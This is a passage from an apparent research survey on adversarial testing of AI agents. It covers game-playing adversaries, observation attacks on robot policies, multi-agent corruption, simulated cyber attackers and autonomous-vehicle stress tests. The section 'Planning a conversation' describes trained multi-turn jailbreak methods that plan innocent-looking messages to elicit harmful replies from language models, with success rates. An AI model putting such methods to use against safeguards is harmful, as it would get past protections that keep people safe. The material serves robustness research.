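The fall to 24% is encouraging, but Ju and colleagues tested only the existing adversary. Tseng and colleagues' hardened programs also did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones. KataGo has since gained transformer networks that are significantly stronger at about the same speed, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a 2026 announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The experiments above used older networks, so they don't show how well the new ones resist a fresh adversary.

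### Varying the layout and the other player together

Lan and colleagues could find positions where KataGo blunders but could not steer a game into them. They suggest training an opponent to do so, which would combine the two attack surfaces. Studies of other games have already searched over the environment and the other player together.

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) explains that the layout an agent finds hardest can depend on its opponent. An empty arena may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hardest against a defensive one. The paper measures difficulty by regret, which is how much better the best possible policy would do than the agent in the same situation, and illustrates the point with invented regret values for three opponents and four layouts.

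| Opponent | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 | Layout 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A tester who chooses the layout and the opponent separately, each for the highest average regret, picks layout 3 and opponent C. That pair gives a regret of 0.4, but opponent A on layout 1 gives 0.6. Improving one choice at a time may not help, because changing only the layout or only the opponent from that pair never raises the regret above 0.4.

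Samvelyan and colleagues found the same thing in two real games, one in which players hunt each other through a maze with laser beams and one in which they race cars. They measured an agent's estimated regret on 16 random layouts of each game, against every opponent in a collection of the agent's earlier versions. In both games, choosing the layout and the opponent separately missed the pair with the highest estimated regret.

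MAESTRO, a method for training agents, keeps a separate list of difficult layouts for each opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, notes that with only one layout the method only chooses opponents by regret. With many layouts, the opponents influenced which mazes it chose. It favoured larger grids at first, but after more skilful opponents joined the collection, larger mazes caused less regret and it moved to small ones with many walls, where the players meet sooner. Methods that chose layouts without considering the opponent also favoured many walls, but didn't shrink the grid as much.

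These comparisons used an agent that was still learning or had just finished. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a fixed target in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They used their method, MADRID, to test TiZero, a set of agents that had trained for 45 days to play eleven-a-side simulated football.

MADRID varies the starting positions of the ball and 20 players, along with a reference policy that takes over one team. Of the 51 reference policies, 48 were earlier versions of TiZero and three were the game's built-in bots. To estimate regret, MADRID runs the reference policy against TiZero from a given position, then TiZero against itself from the same position. A goal for the first team counts as 1 and a goal against it as −1. The regret is the first result minus the second, averaged over four repetitions. The estimate can only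 be as good as the reference policies, but a positive average suggests that TiZero could have done better from that position.

The search keeps an archive with one slot for each combination of 160 areas of the pitch and 51 reference policies. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and keeps the new position if it has higher regret than the one already in the matching slot. A position can only replace one from the same area of the pitch, so the archive stays varied. This avoids the problem in Go, where nothing pushed the adversary to search for a second exploit once the first one worked.

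From random positions, TiZero was stronger than all 51 reference policies, but in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The matches lasted only 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full game, yet the reference policy scored against TiZero about 70% of the time.

TiZero made some basic mistakes, such as passing to players who were clearly offside, shooting from narrow angles and sometimes kicking the ball into its own goal. A reference policy often scored from the same positions. TiZero also struggled against an opponent that walked slowly with the ball, because its defenders always sprinted and tried to block the player instead of tackling.

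Only the last of these clearly depends on how the other team behaves. In the own-goal and offside cases, the reference policy mainly shows that TiZero could have done better, so a search over positions alone might have found them. Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. Both found less regret, but neither varied only the positions or only the opponents. The stronger evidence for a joint search therefore comes from MAESTRO's regret measurements, which show that choosing each part separately can miss the worst combination.

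## When does a two-level adversary beat a flat one?

Searching over layouts and opponents together enlarges the attack space, and a long horizon enlarges it further. A two-level adversary tries to keep the search manageable by making a few broad decisions at the upper level and leaving the details to the lower one.

Such shortcuts can make the search much smaller, but they do so by excluding possible attacks. The delivery robot's adversary reports the true cell or one of its four neighbours at each of 20 steps, so it has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences to choose from. If it has to hold each choice for five steps, it makes only four choices, and 5⁴ = 625 sequences remain. If it instead has to intervene at exactly two steps, it can pick the steps in 190 ways and the shifts in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, which leaves 3,040 sequences.

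The two rules exclude different failures from the search. An adversary that must hold each choice can't find failures that depend on a brief error, such as one wrong reading beside the stairwell followed by correct ones. Failures that need steady pressure, such as a drift that takes the robot a little further off course at every step, are out of reach if the adversary is allowed only two interventions. Two testers who each searched one of these spaces completely might find none of the same failures, because the spaces have no sequence in common. An adversary that holds its choices alters 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 readings, never two.

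The gain can be large for the failures that remain. Suppose the robot falls if the adversary shifts the robot's position to the left at every step from 6 to 10. An adversary that chooses at random at each step produces this pattern once in 3,125 attempts on average, while one that keeps the same choice for all five steps produces it once in five.

A second level doesn't have to shrink the attack space in this way. The upper level could set an aim every five steps, such as "steer the robot towards the stairs", while the lower level still chooses a reading at every step. If the lower level can learn any response to any aim, all 95 trillion sequences remain possible and only the order of the search changes. A fixed lower level limits the adversary to the sequences that level produces in response to the upper level's aims. If the robot behaves predictably and the upper level chooses from three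 aims four times, there are at most 3⁴ = 81 such sequences.

### Choosing a direction before choosing a picture

PA-AD, the two-level attack on observations mentioned earlier, has a fixed lower level but can in principle still produce the worst attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. (This is a different team from the one that built SHIFT.) A false reading does harm only by changing the target's action probabilities, so an adversary can first decide how to change them and then look for a suitable reading.

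The upper level, called the director, observes the true state s and picks a direction d, which is a list of numbers, one per action, that add up to zero. Suppose the robot would move right with probability 0.7, move up with probability 0.2 and wait with probability 0.1. The direction (−1, +1, 0) means "take probability from right and give it to up". The lower level, called the actor, then solves

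maximise ‖π(· | o) − π(· | s)‖ over o in B(s), subject to π(· | o) − π(· | s) pointing along d.

The actor might find a reading that changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The robot acts on that reading, and the director learns from the negative of the robot's reward. The actor is an optimiser that uses the gradients of the robot's network and does not learn.

If the target always takes its top-rated action, the director just picks an action, and the actor looks for the reading that gives that action the largest lead over the others. In an Atari game, the director therefore chooses among at most 18 actions, while a flat adversary must set thousands of pixel values. For robots with continuous actions, the actor looks for the reading that brings the robot's action closest to the one the director picked.

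Sun and colleagues proved two results that justify the split. First, at least one optimal attack always pushes as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction. When the action probabilities at one state change along a straight line, the policy's value moves in one direction only, so pushing further in a harmful direction never reduces the harm. The actor can therefore ignore weaker pushes. Second, for any fixed target and any budget, an optimal director combined with this actor is an optimal attack on observations.

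The theorem requires the actor to solve its problem exactly and the director to reach its optimum, and neither is guaranteed in practice. For targets that choose actions at random, the program replaces the constraint on direction with a bonus for pointing roughly the right way. The actor usually takes a single gradient step, and the director is a neural network that may stop improving too early. Sun and colleagues therefore claim optimality only for the formulation. The formulation of SA-RL, the flat adversary trained on whole episodes, is also optimal. Both therefore have the same best possible result, and any difference in an experiment comes from how well each searches.

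### PA-AD against SA-RL

The table gives the target's average reward. The Atari targets are DQN agents, and the robots are the ones from the earlier SA-RL experiments. "Best other attack" is the strongest attack that doesn't train an adversary on whole episodes.

| Target | No attack | Best other attack | SA-RL (flat) | PA-AD (two-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
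| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

In the Atari games, SA-RL did little or no better than random noise, although it trained for as many steps as PA-AD. The agent's score of 20 in Pong under SA-RL is therefore the result of a failed search. The best per-step attack, which brought the score down to −14, is a more useful comparison, and PA-AD's advantage over it is much smaller. The budget in Pong was also only 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a twentieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers after the program had loaded the image.

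Of the robots, Ant was where PA-AD improved most on the flat adversary. Ant's observations contain 111 numbers, compared with 11 to 17 for the others. On HalfCheetah the flat adversary did more damage, by a margin about as large as the spread between episodes.

PA-AD is also much easier to train successfully. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings on Walker2d. SA-RL brought the reward below 2,000 with only one of them, while PA-AD did so with about a fifth. At those rates, a tester who tried ten combinations at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one such attack with PA-AD and a 5% chance with SA-RL.

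But PA-AD and SA-RL differ in access as well as in the number of levels. PA-AD has white-box access to the target, while SA-RL has only black-box access. In the football experiments of Casper and colleagues, white-box access cut the training an adversary needed by a factor of ten without any second level. PA-AD also starts from a strong position because its actor pushes as far as it can from the first step, even while the director is still choosing at random. A flat learned adversary with access to the same gradients would show how much of the gain comes from having two levels, but the experiments don't include one.

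Whatever explains PA-AD's advantage, it made several hardened robots look much less robust than they had under SA-RL. The Ant that combined two defences earned a reward of 3,765 under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD. The hardened Walker2d's reward fell from 2,908 to 1,042.

Sun and colleagues then hardened robots by training them against PA-AD. PA-AD was the strongest attack on 11 of the 12 hardened robots they tested, and the exception was a Hopper that had trained against it. SA-RL reduced that Hopper's reward to 1,529, while PA-AD reduced it only to 2,521. The director can specify any action that a permitted reading would cause, so the best director could have done at least as much damage as SA-RL. The trained director therefore fell short of its optimum by at least about 1,000 points, probably because the Hopper had learned to resist the attacks that PA-AD's search tends to find. A tester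 who ran only PA-AD would have overestimated the Hopper's robustness.

### Planning a conversation

An adversary that sends messages to a language model can choose from far more actions at each step, since it can send any message. It may also need several messages before the target gives a harmful reply. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) splits this task between two language models. The upper level reads the conversation and the goal, a request that the target should refuse, and writes a short instruction for the next message. The lower level turns the instruction into a message, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

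A guard model, which estimates the probability that a text is unsafe, supplies the reward. For each turn, the upper level receives

harm(target's reply) − harm(adversary's message),

so it earns most when an innocent-looking message leads to a harmful reply. It learns to maximise the discounted total over the conversation. The lower level's reward also includes a bonus for staying close in meaning to the instruction. One score for a whole message doesn't reveal which words earned it, so the training program blanks out one or two tokens at a time, recalculates the score and credits each token with the difference.

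Belaire and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, with requests from the HarmBench collection and up to five turns.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Both levels trained | 75.2% |
| Lower level trained, upper level untrained | 47.0% |
| Upper level trained, lower level untrained | 40.7% |
| Lower level alone | 31.2% |
| Neither level trained | 2.1% |

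The drop from 75.2% to 31.2% may not be a fair measure of what the second level adds. In the full system only the upper level receives the goal, and the paper does not say whether the lower level received it when it worked alone. If it didn't, part of the 44-point gap comes from that missing information. The lower level's 31.2% success rate doesn't show that it had the goal, because the test counted any reply that the guard model rated harmful, whether or not the reply answered the original request.

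The version with an untrained upper level avoids this problem because its upper level still received the goal. Training that level raised success from 47.0% to 75.2%, which is better evidence that learning to plan helps. Neither half-trained version was especially strong, since WildTeaming, an existing method, reached 65.0% against the same target.

In a separate test, conversations lasted up to 30 turns and the target could see the whole exchange. The two-level adversary succeeded in 95.0% of HarmBench cases against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 35.0% for the lower level alone. Against the larger GPT-4o, the rates were 55.0% and 12.5%. The two-level adversary's messages were also more varied, with a diversity score of 0.92 compared with 0.55. This score is the average distance in meaning between messages on similar topics, not the number of separate weaknesses found. The doubt about the goal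 also applies to the diversity scores, because an adversary that isn't given its goals is unlikely to vary its messages between them.

The upper level can be very simple. In another version, it chose among ten fixed instructions, and the program filled in the topic and the original request. This version succeeded in 96.0% of cases against Llama-3.1-8B, with a diversity of 0.85, but in 43.5% against GPT-4o, so instructions written for each attack seem to matter more against a harder target.

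### Exploring many conversations with one policy

DialTree explores conversations in a structured way without a second level. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model that receives the goal, writes out some reasoning and then writes a message. The reasoning is a kind of plan, but the same policy produces both it and the message.

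During training, DialTree tries four messages at each point in a conversation, sends each to the target, and continues from each reply. Five turns would give 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations, so the program prunes branches that have the wrong format or have drifted off topic, then keeps a limited random selection of the rest. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if a guard model judges any reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Because several branches share the same beginning, the policy can learn which message at a given turn led to a harmful reply. In testing, the trained policy holds a single conversation without a tree.

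DialTree trained against one small model and then succeeded in 81.5% of cases on average against 12 others, 44.2 percentage points more than the best earlier method. In a smaller experiment on three targets, using the tree raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 points over separate conversations with the same pruning. Removing the pruning from the tree lowered the success rate by 25 points, so pruning useless branches contributed more than branching did.

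Branching also made the training conversations more varied, up to a limit. Guo and colleagues found that the overlap in wording between conversations fell from 0.55 with one message per turn to 0.16 with four, then rose to 0.27 with eight, as the extra messages began to repeat each other.

DialTree's results suggest that the 31.2% from the two-level study is a poor guide to what a flat adversary can do. Against Llama-3.1-8B, with the full conversation visible and five turns each, DialTree succeeded in 81.5% of cases and the two-level adversary in 62.5%. These figures can't rank the methods, because the studies used different judges and training data. However, both studies tested X-Teaming, an earlier method, on this model and got similar results (43% and 41%), which suggests that the two tests were similarly difficult.

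A second level may still help in longer conversations. DialTree's success rose as Guo and colleagues extended training conversations from one turn to five, but it fell slightly at seven. They suspect that a single reward for the whole conversation gives too little guidance at that length, and suggest adding rewards for intermediate progress. An upper level that sets intermediate aims would be one way to do this, but they did not test one.

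### Choosing which agents to corrupt

In a large team, the adversary has to decide which agents to take over before it decides how they should behave. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a two-level problem. The upper level picks k of the N agents at the start, and the lower level trains the most harmful policy for them. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight agents from 64, and evaluating each group properly would mean training a new adversary. The paper shows that choosing the group is NP-hard.

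They separate the levels by estimating how much damage a group could do without training it. For each agent i, they learn a value V from recordings of the team working normally, using

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)] − (εᵢ + ξ + εᵢξ) · ‖Qᵢ‖.

The expectation E is the ordinary value of continuing. Qᵢ contains the estimated values of agent i's possible actions, and ‖Qᵢ‖ is their overall size. εᵢ is the adversary's control over agent i, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the average of εᵢ across the team. If the adversary fully controls eight of 64 agents, ξ is 0.125. The multiplier is then 1.25 for a corrupted agent and 0.125 for the others, which lose value only because some of their teammates are corrupted.

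The upper level adds agents to the attacked group one at a time, and its reward for each is the predicted fall in the team's value. It can choose greedily or learn to look ahead. Once the group is complete, the lower level trains a harmful policy for it. Li and colleagues compared the predictions with the results of real attacks in two environments and found correlations of 0.97 and 0.91.

The table gives the team's reward after an attack in two of the three environments, where a lower reward means more damage. Battle is a fight between two large armies, and Taxi is a task of matching drivers to passengers.

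| Task | Random group | Both levels trained together | Separate, greedy | Separate, looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 18 of 144 agents | 731 | 686 | 611 | 505 |
| Battle, 72 of 144 agents | −1,809 | −2,354 | −2,580 | −2,838 |
| Taxi, 4 of 100 agents | 34 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Taxi, 36 of 100 agents | 884 | 893 | 770 | 652 |

In 17 of 18 tasks, at least one of the separated versions beat every alternative. Training both levels together did worse on four of the 18 than picking a group at random. Li and colleagues suggest that the joint problem may be too hard for reinforcement learning without guidance. The upper level can't distinguish a bad group from a good one whose policy hasn't been trained enough, while the lower level has to keep adapting to new groups.

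Looking ahead beat the greedy version in 10 of the 18 tasks, and Li and colleagues found it most useful when there were many agents to corrupt. They also proved that separating the levels doesn't change the best solution. This guarantee again applies to the formulation, not to what the search finds in practice, since neural networks only approximate the values and neither version is certain to find the best group.

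The upper level exposes weaknesses that a test with a fixed group of corrupted agents would miss. In Battle, the most valuable agents to corrupt were those on the side facing the enemy. In Taxi, they were the drivers near the centre, where most requests arise. A single corrupted driver could also block other drivers heading there.

### Planners and executors against a cyber defender

*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of two-level adversary in simulated computer networks. In both, a planner picks a tactic, a part of the network and a level of risk, and an executor chooses the action at each step. One kind uses two policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the other uses two language models with no training on the task. An attack succeeds if it disrupts at least one machine while a trained defender protects the network. The table gives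 results for the best version of each kind over 200 episodes.

| Network | Steps | Learned policies | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-4, several security zones | Up to 500 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 100 | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 150 | 0.0% | 55.0% |

Every version of the adversary gained a foothold in every episode, so they differed only in the later stages of the attack. On the largest network, the learned policies almost never obtained full control of a machine, but the best language model did so in 91% of episodes. In CAGE-4, that language model obtained full control in 96% of episodes but disrupted a machine in only 18%. A tester who used one kind of adversary on one network could therefore have misidentified the stage at which the defender was weak.

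The reversal could also have causes other than network size. The largest network confines an attacker to the part it enters first, and its defender was trained separately. The learned policies earned points for each stage of an attack in both Cyberwheel networks, but nothing for the early stages in CAGE-4, where they did well, so a lack of intermediate rewards doesn't explain their failure in the largest network.

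Shaikh and colleagues did not include a flat adversary, so their comparison can't show whether a second level helped. One of their checks suggests that it didn't help in CAGE-4. When they scrambled the learned planner's instructions, the executor took exactly the same number of each kind of action as before. The most successful adversary on that network had both a planner and an executor, but the planner's instructions seem to have had no effect on what the executor did.

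### When a second level helps

A second level is most useful when the adversary has a huge number of raw options and only a few of the differences between them matter. PA-AD benefits from this in Atari games, where thousands of pixel values affect the game only through the target's choice among a handful of actions. Sun and colleagues point out that the advantage reverses when the target has many more actions than its observation has numbers, because the director then searches a larger space than a flat adversary would. In CartPole, a small pole-balancing task with four observed numbers and two actions, SA-RL and PA-AD ended up with equally damaging attacks, but PA-AD found them sooner.

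Delayed reward can make even a small problem hard. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Although the observation has only two numbers, SA-RL reduced the target's score only to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199.45, almost the minimum of −200. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the task's sparse rewards, which give the search little guidance. PA-AD depends less on chance because its lower-level actor always makes the largest change it can. The gain may come more from the actor's strong default behaviour than from the director's planning. DialTree shows that a flat adversary can also cope with delayed reward if its training explores well.

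The lower level must also be able to carry out the plan. Sun and colleagues attacked an agent hardened to play BankHeist, another Atari game, with a budget of 1/255. For more than 98% of the agent's decisions, its developers had certified that no change within that budget would alter the action. The agent scored about 1,237 without an attack and about the same under every attack, including PA-AD. A better director couldn't have helped, because the actor had almost no way to change what the agent did. On RoadRunner, with a budget of 3/255, the actor could still influence a different hardened agent. The best per-step attack reduced that agent's score to 9,808, and PA-AD reduced it to 1,366.

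## How do the adversary's reward and the rules on valid attacks select failures?

Two adversaries that can make the same changes within the same budget may still find different failures if their rewards differ. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran ordinary adaptive stress testing (AST) on two simulated cars approaching a pedestrian crossing. In all 25 failures it found, the first car had stopped well short of the crossing, and a pedestrian then came too close to the car.

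AST is rewarded for finding any failure and for keeping the disturbances likely, and it did both. But the car could not have avoided these failures, and the engineers learned nothing from the last one that they had not learned from the first. Corso and colleagues therefore tried two changes to the reward, one for each problem.

### Counting only the car's mistakes

The first change uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that assigns responsibility for accidents. RSS uses road users' speeds, reaction times and braking to calculate minimum safe distances lengthwise and sideways. When road users are closer than both distances, the situation is dangerous, and the car must make a "proper response", such as braking at a specified rate. A car that makes the proper response is not to blame, even if it hits someone.

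Let f be the fraction of steps at which the car responds improperly. Under the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if f is above a chosen threshold. If the episode ends without such a collision, the adversary's penalty depends on f instead of the distance between the car and the pedestrian. This is meant to steer the search towards bad driving, but the printed formula increases the penalty as f rises, which would steer the search away from it. The formula probably has a sign error. The penalty for unlikely disturbances stays the same.

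Corso and colleagues trained an adversary with each reward in a scenario with one pedestrian, then sampled 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the RSS reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the steps. In one collision, sensor noise caused the car to drive into the pedestrian without stopping.

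Whether the car is to blame for a collision depends on settings such as its reaction time. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay, and they warn that such choices affect which failures AST finds. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second. At the braking rate Corso and colleagues use, 0.7 g, a car that brakes immediately stops in 9 metres, so it is to blame if it hits the pedestrian. A car with a one-second reaction time needs 20 metres to stop, so it can be blameless.

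The second change encourages variety by giving each new failure a bonus based on its average distance from the best failures found so far. To measure the distance between two episodes, the search divides each road user's path into segments, averages the position in each segment, and calculates how far apart the corresponding averages are. The table gives the results for the two-car scenario, where both searches ran for the same number of iterations.

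| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With variety bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving program. The other 15 were still the pedestrian's fault, because this bonus doesn't depend on who is to blame. The bonus is also based on distance on the road, so the adversary can earn some of it by causing the same collision a few metres away. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

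### The problem of blame

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden also criticise AST for finding collisions that are mostly the pedestrian's fault. They give the further example of an adversary that learned to drive into the target from behind at high speed. We learn little about the target from such a crash, because the adversary would be at fault on a real road and the target could hardly have avoided it.

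One solution is to restrict what the adversary can do. In one car-following setup, the adversary drives the car in front, so the target behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. The adversary cannot tamper with the target's sensors, brake harder than 6 m/s² or leave a set range of speeds. Its reward is 1 divided by the time gap between the cars, capped at 100.

Kuutti and colleagues tested two neural networks trained to stay two seconds behind the car in front, one by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither had crashed in ten hours of conventional testing. The imitation-learning network looked safer because its smallest gap was 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the other. The table gives the average number of collisions in a training run of 2,500 episodes.

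| Speeds allowed to the adversary | Imitation driver | Reinforcement-learning driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 487 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 800 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644 | 2.0 |

The imitation driver was much less robust than the other driver, which crashed only when the adversary could exceed 30 m/s (108 km/h). Many real cars go faster than that, but a tester who limited the adversary to 17–30 m/s, the range in which both drivers had trained, would have found no collisions involving the other driver.

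Each training run settled on one way of causing a crash, and the runs differed. One adversary kept speeding up and slowing down until the imitation driver was accelerating close behind it, then braked as hard as it could. Another slowed right down, accelerated to top speed, and braked while the imitation driver was catching up. Kuutti and colleagues trace both attacks to the same flaw, which is that the imitation driver keeps accelerating to close a gap longer than two seconds, even if the car in front is already braking.

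A careful driver can often make up for someone else's mistake, so a crash can be avoidable even for a driver who isn't at fault. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses avoidability as the test. Its adversary, CARS, aims for collisions that a model of a "careful and competent driver" would have avoided in the same situation. The standard comes from a United Nations regulation, but there are several models of such a driver.

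On recorded city traffic, 88.7% of the collisions that CARS caused were avoidable according to the main model, 79.7% according to a Japanese model and 97.1% according to RSS. All three models classified 73.8% of the collisions as avoidable and 2.2% as unavoidable. For the remaining 24%, whether the tester reports a failure of the car or discards the case depends on the model used.

### Letting people mark the danger

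AST requires an estimate of how unusual each disturbance is, which is difficult to make when the disturbances are decisions such as "change lane" or "brake". Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, faced this problem on a simulated three-lane highway. The adversary chose one of five actions for each of the eight cars nearest the target, giving 390,625 combinations at every step. Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the likelihood term with a reward for reaching dangerous, or "critical", states.

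They first tried to identify these states from the target's own estimates, by subtracting the average value of its actions from the value of the best one. This resembles the rule Lin and colleagues used to time their attacks, but the score can be high in safe states and low in dangerous ones. A car following at a safe distance with traffic on both sides gets a high score because changing lanes would cause a crash. When a crash is already unavoidable, the score is low because all actions are equally bad.

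They then had people label recorded states as dangerous or not, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The network makes several predictions for each state, with mean μ and variance σ². The adversary's reward at each step is

(1 − σ²) · β · μ + σ² · h(s),

where β is a constant and h(s) is a simpler measure based on the distance to the car ahead. The more the predictions vary, the more the reward relies on h(s).

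For one of two starting configurations, the median share of steps that broke the RSS rules in a failing episode was 21% when the adversary's reward was h(s) alone and 32% with the human labels. The scores based on the target's own estimates gave only a slight improvement. None of these rewards included RSS, so it is a fairly independent check. However, an adversary that earns a reward for every dangerous step will favour long stretches of bad driving over a single sudden error. It also no longer looks for likely failures, and it gets little help in finding dangers that the people labelling the states didn't recognise.

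*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* identifies critical states without labels, by learning where a random action would hurt the target most. In Sumo, the target normally lost 65% of its matches. Random actions at arbitrary moments raised this to 68%, and the same number of random actions at the critical moments raised it to 88%. This method directly measures how much a mistake hurts the target, but doesn't show whether an adversary could cause that mistake.

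### Bonuses for exploring

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) adds an exploration bonus to the adversary's ordinary reward to keep it from settling on the first attack that succeeds, and compares four versions of this bonus. The state-coverage bonus rewards the adversary for spreading its current visits over many states. The policy-coverage bonus rewards it for reaching states that have been rare throughout its training. The risk bonus rewards it for luring the target towards a chosen state, by default the target's starting position. The divergence bonus rewards it for acting differently from its own earlier policies.

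These bonuses were tested with small changes to the observations of simulated robots. The table gives the target's average score. A score near 1 means the target almost always completes its task. Every attack on a given robot had the same perturbation budget. The "no bonus" attack is SA-RL with the same simple reward for failure.

| Task | No attack | No bonus | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
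|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, cross a line | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah, cross a line | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Humanoid, stand up | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Ant, find a goal among four rooms | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Only the risk bonus defeated Walker2d almost every time, but it had no effect on HalfCheetah or the humanoid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it suits attacks on robots that fall over easily. They recommend starting with the policy coverage bonus, which had the best average, and then trying the others.

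A bonus can also distract the adversary from its real goal, so Zheng and colleagues reduce the bonus's weight whenever the attack gets worse. With the risk bonus, this adjustment cut the score on Ant from 0.74 to 0.22. But it doesn't always help. On Walker2d, the best result was 0.80 with the adjustment and −0.04 without it.

In You Shall Not Pass, the policy-coverage bonus with this adjustment raised the adversary's win rate from 60% to 84%. The blocker learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the ground. Its body and permitted moves were the same, so the bonus led the search to a different failure. This failure may be less surprising, because a skilled blocker can stop a competent runner. A masking test would help show whether this runner was confused or just blocked.

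### One failure per cell

Exploration bonuses help the search, but it still produces a single adversary, whereas quality-diversity search returns a collection of failures. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that many similar crashes are less useful to a developer than a few different ones. They apply quality-diversity search to the starting conditions of an agent with a fixed policy.

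Mazouni and colleagues' search alters stored tests and keeps only the best attack in each cell of a grid, as MADRID did to find TiZero's mistakes in simulated football. In their search, the designer builds the grid from features of the agent's behaviour during an episode, and the best attack is the test that gives the agent the lowest reward. They found more varied faults this way than with an existing policy-testing method, without a larger test budget.

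The archive also helps the search itself. Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with a version that filled the same archive with new random positions instead of altering stored ones. The two did about equally well at first, but the random version fell behind because it could not build on the positions it had already found.

The features determine which failures count as different. Suppose the delivery robot's adversary has found four falls down the stairs, and a fall scores better if the adversary caused it with fewer false position readings.

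| Fall | Side of the stairwell | Step | False readings | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 6 | 1 | The robot cuts the corner too closely |
| B | South | 7 | 2 | The robot cuts the corner too closely |
| C | North | 15 | 2 | The robot cuts the corner too closely |
| D | North | 8 | 5 | The robot follows readings that drift steadily |

If the designer sorts the falls by place and time, the archive looks like this:

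| | Steps 1–10 | Steps 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| North side | A | C |
| South side | B | Empty |

Falls A and D belong in the same cell, and the archive keeps A because it needed fewer false readings. The archive then contains three failures with the same cause and none caused by drift. If the designer instead sorts by the number of false readings, with one cell for one or two and another for three or more, the archive keeps only A and D but covers both causes.

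MADRID sorts failures by ball position and reference policy, so the number of filled cells does not measure the number of failure modes. Neither feature identifies an offside pass or an own goal. Samvelyan and colleagues found those by watching the worst cases and grouping them by eye.

Adding features lets a grid distinguish more kinds of behaviour but makes it harder to fill. *AutoQD* (2025), which derives the features automatically from an agent's behaviour, argues that if good solutions occupy a fifth of each feature's range, they occupy about 4% of a two-feature grid and only 0.16% of a four-feature one. Choosing more carefully which stored solutions to alter may not help much. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference for solutions that showed signs of producing lasting additions to the archive. On a robot-arm task and two walking tasks,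 a moderate preference did no better than choosing at random, and a strong one did worse.

### Rewards written by a language model

Automatic measures of variety can separate failures in ways that mean nothing to an engineer. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the language model GPT-4o to write a separate reward for each type of accident: collisions during a left lane change, collisions during a right lane change and rear-end collisions. Each reward is a short program. The one for left lane changes checks that the tested car was changing lanes to the left, limits how sharply the surrounding cars can steer and accelerate, and tests whether the tested car was at fault.

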